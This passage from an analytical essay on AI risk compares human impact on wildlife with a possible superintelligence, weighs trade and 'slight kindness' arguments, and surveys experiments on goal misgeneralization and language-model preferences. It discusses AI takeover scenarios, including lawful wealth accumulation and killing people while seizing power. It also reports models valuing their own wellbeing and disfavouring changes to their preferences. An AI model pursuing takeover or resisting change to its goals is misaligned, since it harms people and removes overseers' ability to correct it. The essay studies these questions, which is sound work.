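People relate to other animals roughly as the quarry machine would relate to the town. Whalers, farmers and commuters pursue goals that no whale, wolf or beetle could state, and they achieve them far better than those animals achieve their own. No other large natural case combines such a gap in capability with goals that the weaker side can't understand. Biologists have measured many of the effects, so we can check steps 3 and 4 of the argument against data as well as theorems.

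### The weight of the world's mammals

Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the biomass, or total living weight, of the world's mammals.

| Mammals | Biomass (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |
| Domestic dogs | 20 |

Farmed pigs together weigh almost twice as much as all wild land mammals, which amount to about three kilograms per person.

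The figures for wild mammals are rough, because Greenspoon and colleagues found global population counts for only 392 land species and used a statistical model to estimate more than 4,400 others. The true totals could be as high as 38 million tonnes on land and 80 million at sea. Even at those totals, people and their livestock would outweigh wild mammals by more than eight to one.

The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute puts wild mammals at 60 million. Data from the nineteenth century are sparse, but only a very large error could account for a change this size. Human brains hardly changed over that period, but people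 gained better ships, guns and fertilisers, and the population grew greatly.

Counting only extinctions misses most of the damage humans have done to other species. Wild marine mammals have lost about 70 per cent of their biomass since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species are recorded as extinct.

Human goals have also changed how much animals move. Milo (2025) estimates that the movement of marine animals, measured by biomass, has halved since 1850 because of industrial fishing and whaling, while human movement has grown about fortyfold. Just by walking, people now account for about six times as much movement as all wild birds, wild land mammals and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined.

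### What people use animals for

Wolves kill deer for food, so a wolf might recognise a human hunter's desire for food, but many other human purposes have no counterpart in an animal's life. In *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined records on 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people use 14,663 of them, or 31 per cent, counting every use that removes animals from the wild, whether or not it kills them.

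People eat only about 55 per cent of the species they use. Recorded uses fall into 18 kinds, including pets, medicine, clothes, trophies and poisons. People catch some songbirds for their song, a purpose the birds cannot know. Of the species they use on land, people keep 74 per cent as pets and eat 39 per cent, with some species in both groups.

Human use threatens 5,775 species, or 39 per cent of those that people use, and 1,859 of these are already at risk of extinction. Darimont and colleagues also compared people with 19 other predators, such as the jaguar and the bigeye tuna. Within each predator's range, people exploited about 5 to 300 times as many vertebrate species as that predator did.

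They attribute this partly to human intelligence, cooperation and technology. Many fish swim in schools, which normally helps protect them from predators but makes them easier to catch in a net. A defence that works against ordinary predators can therefore help a much more capable one, which supports step 4, the claim that the more capable side tends to prevail.

The same data limit how much we can claim for step 3. People make no recorded use of more than two thirds of vertebrate species, and fishing doesn't threaten most of the bony fish they catch. But the study covers only animals people take deliberately. Habitat destruction, invasive species and climate change can harm a species more than hunting does, and they also affect animals people don't take.

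### The blue whale

About 50,000 blue whales are alive today, and together they weigh around 3 million tonnes, or 60 tonnes each. According to Greenspoon and colleagues, there were more than ten times as many before industrial whaling. If whales weighed the same then, the species has lost at least 27 million tonnes, which is more than all wild land mammals weigh now.

Much of the oil from twentieth-century whaling went into margarine and soap. A whale could notice a ship and dive to escape, but it had no way to form a concept of margarine. Knowing why it was hunted would not have helped the whale unless that also gave it a way to outrun the ship, damage it or persuade the crew to stop.

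Whalers killed blue whales for their oil, which was used to make margarine, and not out of hostility. The modesty of that goal did not make the whales safer. Margarine matters much less to people than survival does to a whale, but the whales could not make their interests count in the decision.

### Species that gained and species left alone

Some animals have done very well out of human goals they do not understand. About 45 million white-tailed deer now make up roughly a tenth of the biomass of wild land mammals. Their numbers in North America have recovered over the past century to about what they were before European colonisation. Greenspoon and colleagues think that several kinds of deer have benefited from the decline of predators such as the grey wolf.

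Raccoons also live more densely around people than in the wild. So do rats, although people have been trying to get rid of them for centuries. Rats are an exception to step 4, because they have survived an open conflict with a far more capable species. They breed quickly, hide well and are usually easier to put up with than to wipe out. Humans breed slowly and live in large, conspicuous settlements, so they could not easily survive the same way.

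The most successful large mammals, by total weight, are the ones people find useful. Cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than all humans combined. But biomass doesn't measure how well animals live, and many farm animals spend their lives in crowded sheds. Cats and dogs generally live better because people enjoy their company. Domestic cats weigh about 2 million tonnes in total, more than all of Africa's savanna elephants.

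People protect some animals they could profitably kill. Wild marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades, after most countries stopped commercial whaling. Some life is so small or remote that human goals barely affect it. *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales* (Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues, 2021) reports that human impacts have greatly reduced the biomass of marine life in the largest third of the size range, with no comparable loss among bacteria and other tiny organisms.

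An animal was in danger if people wanted its body or its habitat. It was more likely to do well if it was useful to people while alive, could live on what they left behind, or belonged to a species they cared about. The outcome in these cases did not depend on whether the animal understood what people were doing.

A species can also stop being useful to humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after people invented the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Soares expects that the number of cattle could fall in the same way if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

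### How far the comparison applies to AI

The data cover thousands of affected species but only one very capable species, humans. They are therefore good evidence that human goals have affected other animals, but much weaker evidence about the effects of most possible goals. Adding another 10,000 species to the records would improve the evidence about people without improving the evidence about machines.

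Human goals also come from human bodies. People hunted whales partly to make margarine from their fat, but an AI doesn't need food. An AI that seeks electricity is more likely to compete with people for land, water and sunlight than to hunt them, so habitat loss is a closer parallel than whaling. The theorems about resource-seeking suggest that many goals are likely to lead to some competition of this kind, but they don't establish how much.

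A larger difference is that people design and train AI systems and can refuse to build them, whereas whales had no influence over how human brains developed. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and invading aliens partly because people can shape an AI in ways they could never shape an alien civilisation. It still uses human treatment of other species to list what could go wrong, from habitat destruction to accidental human extinction.

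Over many generations, people bred wolves into dogs that fit into human households and mostly do what their owners want. Being the designers helped them, but they were also much more capable than the dogs, and could keep the puppies they liked and get rid of the rest. The designers of a very capable AI would eventually be less capable than it, so they would have to get its goals right before they lost the ability to correct them.

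People can design AI systems or decide not to build them, which makes an AI with alien goals less likely to exist. This doesn't weaken the five-step argument, which is only about what such an AI would mean if it existed.

Unlike whales, people can also bargain. If bargaining works, a far more capable AI might still leave people much of what they need.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Ants are weak, but they could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into small cracks. Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, therefore thinks that the common argument that an advanced AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants, misunderstands why people don't trade with ants.

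Grace estimates what an ant colony might earn by cleaning. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs roughly 3 dollars as sugar, so 5 dollars might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip an animal's carcass in a few weeks, which suggests they can move about 70 grams of food a day, more than the crumbs Grace would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about 35 dollars an hour.

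According to Grace, the deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory or stable identity needed to keep a promise. Even a very simple agreement would save ants' lives. If people could offer ants honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, they would have less reason to poison them. An AI could make people an offer like this in plain language.

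The offer would not have to mention the AI's final goal, so our inability to understand that goal is no great obstacle to trade. The quarry machine already buys gravel from suppliers who have no idea what the patterns are for. Grace similarly argues that we and an AI could agree that one side should move out of the way, even if most of the AI's concepts are beyond us.

But ants can do things that people can't, and people may not always have a similar advantage over AI. Grace accepts that AI systems might eventually do everything people do, but not necessarily as soon as they become powerful. Until then, people might find many niches, much as ants could if they spoke English. After that, the outcome depends on whether trade can support people who are worse than AI at everything.

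### Comparative advantage

Under the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
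|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its advantage is greater in buns. In the time each country takes to make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15. So Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and both have done less work than if they had made everything themselves.

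The example shows that each country does better with trade than without it, but not that either earns enough to live on. Suppose the quarry machine needs glass rods checked for cracks. It can do as much checking as a person does in a day for 10 cents' worth of electricity, so it will never pay more than 10 cents for a day's work. If it pays 9 cents, it saves a cent a day, and a townsperson with no other work earns about 33 dollars a year instead of nothing. Both gain, but the townsperson still starves if a year's food costs 1,000 dollars.

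People who own farmland could feed themselves without the job. But suppose solar panels on a field would earn the machine $5,000 a year. The owner could rent out the field and live well. A tenant farmer would have to match the rent the machine offers or leave, and food prices would rise as panels covered more fields. The law of comparative advantage assumes that land ownership is settled and that everyone remains alive and able to work.

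Yudkowsky points out that after cars arrived, it was not always profitable to feed a horse, and some horses went to glue factories. European colonists could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the colonists than the trade.

Taking land by force may not be worthwhile even when the land is valuable, because fighting also uses resources. Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky refutes a bad argument for trade without showing that AIs would prefer to take what they want. People could resist, so trading with them might take fewer resources than fighting them. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced technology could kill people using almost no resources. One objector doubted that it would ever take none at all. Trade therefore protects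 people best while they can still make theft difficult, as they probably could when the quarry machine was one customer among many.

### The cost of sparing people

Some people expect superintelligent machines to leave Earth alone because space contains so much more energy and material. Yudkowsky replies that a small cost is still a cost. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth's sunlight as it is, the AI would have to leave a gap. The share of sunlight that reaches Earth is

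r² ÷ 4d²

where r is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The answer is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will send it to any particular stranger. An AI that cared about people would not need vast resources to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

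The essay also considers why an AI would want so much energy. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, Yudkowsky thinks its makers would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. These are reasons to expect that at least one AI will have large ambitions, but not that every AI will.

Several LessWrong commenters disliked the comparison with Arnault. He gives large sums to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare something for the poor would have been right. Humans would also be asking an AI to let them keep a planet they already have, rather than asking for a gift. One commenter suggested imagining that Arnault takes over a company that made $77 a year, makes it worth billions, and hears that its founder will starve without the $77. A human would probably pay. In reply, another commenter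 imagined an AI asking why its human creators deserved a planet more than all the earlier AIs that had also helped to create it.

Both sides can accept Yudkowsky's narrow claim that an AI with no concern for people would not give up even a tiny amount to keep them alive. It might still spare them for trade or to avoid a fight, but otherwise their survival would depend on whether an AI cared about them at least slightly.

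### Soares and Christiano on slight kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why a completely indifferent AI would destroy humanity. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use. Earth would freeze if the AI used all the sunlight. People who had built one superintelligence might build another that could become a dangerous rival, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever.

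Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that its resources would increase by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for or against people would determine whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment.

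In another discussion with Soares, Christiano measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, would spend more than a millionth. Christiano therefore found it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. AI systems learn from human writing, and their trainers reward them for seeming kind. If their preferences are as messy as human ones, some might well include a little concern for others.

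Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He might pay 5 dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship, which would satisfy his values rather than theirs. An AI could similarly care about people in some way and turn them into something they would hate to become. Soares thought that few of the many ways to care about weaker agents would leave people alive and well.

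Christiano answered that people who want to help another creature usually notice when it objects. If humans met an alien species that said human help was as bad as murder, most people would try something else or leave the aliens alone. They would not need a complete theory of what the aliens ought to want.

The discussion changed both their views a little. Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them. Christiano found one argument for pessimism compelling, which was that evolution mostly stopped shaping human values before people became powerful, but companies keep training AI systems as they become more capable, so kindness may disappear if it is a serious handicap in training. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, mainly because AIs might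 fight each other, kill people while seizing power, or have preferences that conflict with human survival.

Christiano's case for slight kindness seems stronger as an objection to near-certain extinction than as a reason to feel safe. Humans are the only species known to be kind in his sense, and they reduced the blue whale population by more than nine tenths. Slight concern protects the weak only when sparing them takes fewer resources than the strong are willing to give up. If an AI would give up a millionth of its resources for people and controlled all the Sun's energy, people would get about 2,200 times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. If it controlled only Earth's land, they would get about 150 square kilometres, less than the area of many large cities. The same AI could therefore be ruinous to people before it left Earth, even if it would be generous after spreading through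 the Solar System.

A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* suggested that if an AI might acquire a trace of human kindness, it might also acquire a trace of the human pleasure in power or in an enemy's suffering. Christiano had set such preferences aside to discuss indifference. Because an AI might have them, human survival would not prove that things had gone well.

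### An AI that keeps the law

A very capable AI could also gain control of most of the world without breaking any laws. Suppose people give AI systems legal rights, including the right to own property, vote and hold office. Most of the AIs have alien goals, but they keep their contracts and pay their taxes. Because they are better at business than people, they gradually acquire most of the wealth and hold most of the important offices. People continue to live comfortably.

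This could happen even while people were getting richer. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 2 per cent.

| Years | AI share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 61 | 50% | 3.3 times |
| 90 | 90% | 5.9 times |

Whether this is a takeover is partly a question of wording, since nobody has used force or fraud. People could reasonably call it one because they no longer make the main decisions, and still think it had turned out well. It would matter to humans either way, because wages, rents and laws would mostly depend on the AIs' goals, and people would have to live with the results even if they couldn't understand those goals.

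In this scenario, people avoid the violence that humans have inflicted on other species, but they still face other dangers. Even if people were six times as rich, they could lose an auction for farmland or river water to buyers who owned nine times as much as all of humanity. They might also sign contracts they didn't understand. One LessWrong commenter asks how people could respect the property rights of dogs, since it would be so easy to cheat a dog out of everything it owned. The commenter suggests a basic income, so that such losses would not be permanent. If AIs held most of the votes, that income would last only as long as they were willing to pay it.

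## Experiments on what trained systems pursue

To find out what a trained machine will pursue, we can train a system, change its surroundings and watch what it does. This is more direct than studying whales and cattle, from which we can learn little about machines' goals. How the results bear on the argument depends on whether people could understand the system's goal, how well the system pursued it, and whether anyone outside the experiment had a reason to care.

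### Strange moves toward a known goal

In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and move 37 of the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The move was exceptionally strong, and people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that no human had. AlphaGo's method was hard to understand, but everyone watching knew it was trying to win, and people outside Go had little reason to mind.

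Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn such methods from a machine. AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had found that its internal activity encodes many concepts human players use. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

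When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger at each step of the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept, then applied two tests:

- The concept had to be teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in the relevant positions had to improve after studying examples. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
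- The concept had to be new. It had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. Without the pawn's advance, White would have had a losing position.

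Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came without labels or explanations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

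Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. One of them called an idea useful but "not natural".

The study had only four grandmasters, and all of them saw the solutions, so there was no untaught group for comparison. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept. It suggests that people can learn some ideas from examples even when nobody can describe those ideas well in words, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand an AI's strange concepts. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to another program, so we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

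Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of its network, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They say the deeper layers contain "alien representations", but people might still be able to learn whatever has replaced the human concepts there.

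### The right skills and the wrong goal

An AI system can learn a goal that its makers did not intend and pursue it skilfully. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

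The reward was correct, because only the coin earned points. But during training, going right always led to the coin, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go right. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the program was instead heading for the wall by letting the character pass through it. The character kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" was the better description of the goal. However, the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Anyone who had inferred the goal from those estimates would have expected the character to stop.

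Langosco and colleagues also used a small grid world to check that this kind of failure differs from incompetence. They applied the method that Legg helped devise for telling agents from devices. It gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a route leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent, compared with only about 7 per cent for a route that got stuck.

In another of their games, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When Langosco and colleagues put in twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it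 had collected. An observer who knew nothing of its training would find the goal of collecting keys pointless. It makes sense only as an instrumental goal that the program came to pursue for its own sake.

The coin problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a learning method that found the right goal from levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information from those levels. The first two remedies work only if the designers know which features to separate. That was easy with the coin, but a system that works in hospitals or markets will meet many features that happened to go together in training, and its designers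 may not notice them all.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what goals would result from different kinds of training. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. In the test, each maze contained two objects, often ones the agent had never seen, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first.

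The agents were largely consistent in choosing between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. For example, an agent that learned to find crosses and then diamonds might still be drawn to crosses.

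These agents usually chose objects by shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where a program trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So the unintended goal depends on details of the set-up that few designers would think about. In all these games, though, researchers could work out a plausible goal by moving a few objects around. The systems would have gained nothing by hiding their goals, or from the world outside the game.

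### Goal misgeneralization in language models

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a similar failure into a small language model. They wrote two characters, Alice and Bob, who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. Bob does the reverse. After training on examples of both, the model answered as each character about half the time.

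Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model could still answer them, but training had selected Alice, the character that earned the reward, and Alice refused questions labelled B.

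In a version with dates, training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027. Further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers for 2027. If a real system behaved this way, its developers could keep correcting the problems they found and still have the same trouble with each new year's tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately wrote these behaviours into the training examples, and don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in one setting can make behaviour worse in another, but not how often this happens by accident.

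Some unintended changes arise without anyone writing them in. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which additional training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave on many others. Emergent misalignment gives outsiders more reason to care than a missed coin does, because the model might mislead people who ask it about something unrelated. But a model that gives bad advice on many subjects is not necessarily pursuing one goal, and it may not be pursuing any.

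### Preferences that nobody chose

Games have few objects, so researchers can test every pair. To study what language models might want outside games, several teams have asked them to choose between tasks or outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty leading models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. All twenty had similar preferences. They chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, a pattern people would find easy to understand.

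*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much more ambitious study, looked for preferences about the state of the world. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

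They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently at different times, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The probability that the model prefers X to Y is then

P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) ÷ √(σX² + σY²))

- μX and μY are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
- σX² and σY² are their variances, which measure how much each utility fluctuates.
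- Φ turns the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve.

Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.32. The difference in averages is 0.8, and the square root of the combined variance is also 0.8. Dividing gives 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the horse 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. If a model's choices were arbitrary, utilities fitted to some of them would not predict the others well. They also counted cycles, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to 10 dollars, and 10 dollars to a horse. A model that tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

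Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve to the utilities for each country, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same value as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same value as one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

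Anyone can understand these preferences once someone states them, so they are examples of unknown goals rather than inexpressible ones. People would have good reason to care about them if such a model helped decide who received medical aid. But the method can only find preferences about outcomes that researchers think of and describe in words, so it would miss any preference about something for which people have no concept.

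Larger models' preferences were also more alike, probably because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, their preferences are not a random sample of possible goals. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, as Bostrom's argument about keeping goals predicts. But Mazeika and colleagues point out that disliking such a future on a questionnaire is not the same as resisting a change.

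### Wording, coherence and effort

Critics question whether these answers reveal anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys of language models' cultural values. They found that an apparent value may come from the survey's design, and that a model's views on a few issues may not predict its views on others. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests whether a model's general preferences hold when the same choice appears in a more detailed situation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on how researchers ask.

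Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They asked their questions in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options and put the questions after long passages of computer code. For the two OpenAI models they checked, the rankings stayed much the same. But these changes affected only how the questions were presented, so they did not test whether the preferences would make sense if the outcomes changed.

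Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did change the outcomes. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of 100 of the original statements, turning each into a seven-step ladder from least to most desirable. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers a moderate fall in poverty to a new kayak should prefer a large fall to the kayak at least as often. A comparison passed only if the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one.

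| OpenAI model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason made a bigger difference than model size, and the largest of the three models was not the most coherent. This counts against the claim that coherent values simply emerge as models grow. But the test is very strict. If a model chose the fourth step 50 per cent of the time and the fifth 48 per cent, it would fail the comparison. A pass rate of 58.6 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's other choices were senseless.

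How coherent a model's preferences are may also depend on what it is choosing between. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investments were almost perfectly consistent and ignored irrelevant features of the options. Investments have numerical returns and risks, which are much easier to compare than a kayak and a change in the poverty rate.

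Even a coherent preference may have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and found utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version and low in the other. Other language models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which.

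If the models worked harder for what they preferred, the judges should have favoured the first piece. They chose it 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better work and the judges were able to recognise it.

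The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not ignore its promises altogether. When it promised to fund something harmful, their work beat work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, which may explain the difference.

This result matters for the argument about AI because a ranking of outcomes is harmless if it doesn't affect what the system does. A machine that ranked glass patterns first on every questionnaire but never tried to lay them would leave the town's river alone. However, the experiment tested only the quality of short pieces of writing, and a preference could affect a model's choices without affecting its effort. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which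 painting to save from a fire. The models only had to name a painting, so this is weak evidence of what they would do to save one. The choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* are somewhat better evidence, because the models had to do the tasks they chose.

### Systematic and random errors

A system that behaves badly may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be consistently pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get harder. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

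error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a town needs 60 units of water a day, and someone asks three programs four times each how much it needs.

| Program | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
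|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Second | 56, 64, 56, 64 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Third | 62, 66, 62, 66 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The first program always makes the same error, as if its target were 64. The second program's errors are just as large each time, but they cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues used similar calculations for multiple-choice questions, where choosing the same wrong answer every time counts as bias and switching between answers counts as variance. They also tested models on programming tasks and on questions about AI safety.

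The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. In all of them, a larger share of errors were random on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Size had a less consistent effect. Within one model family, larger models made more systematic errors on easy questions and tended to make more random errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

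Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that takes repeated steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster. The networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

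Critics think the evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. The difference matters because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a better program reduces squared bias from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4. Its total error falls from 32 to 5, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though it has become more reliable on both measures.

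This helps answer a commenter on the post who asked how agents could be getting more incoherent when companies compete to build ones that stay on course for longer tasks. In an exchange with another critic, Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that companies work hard to reduce total error but pay no real attention to how it divides between bias and variance. So both sides can be right if agents complete longer tasks than before while a growing share of their remaining failures is random.

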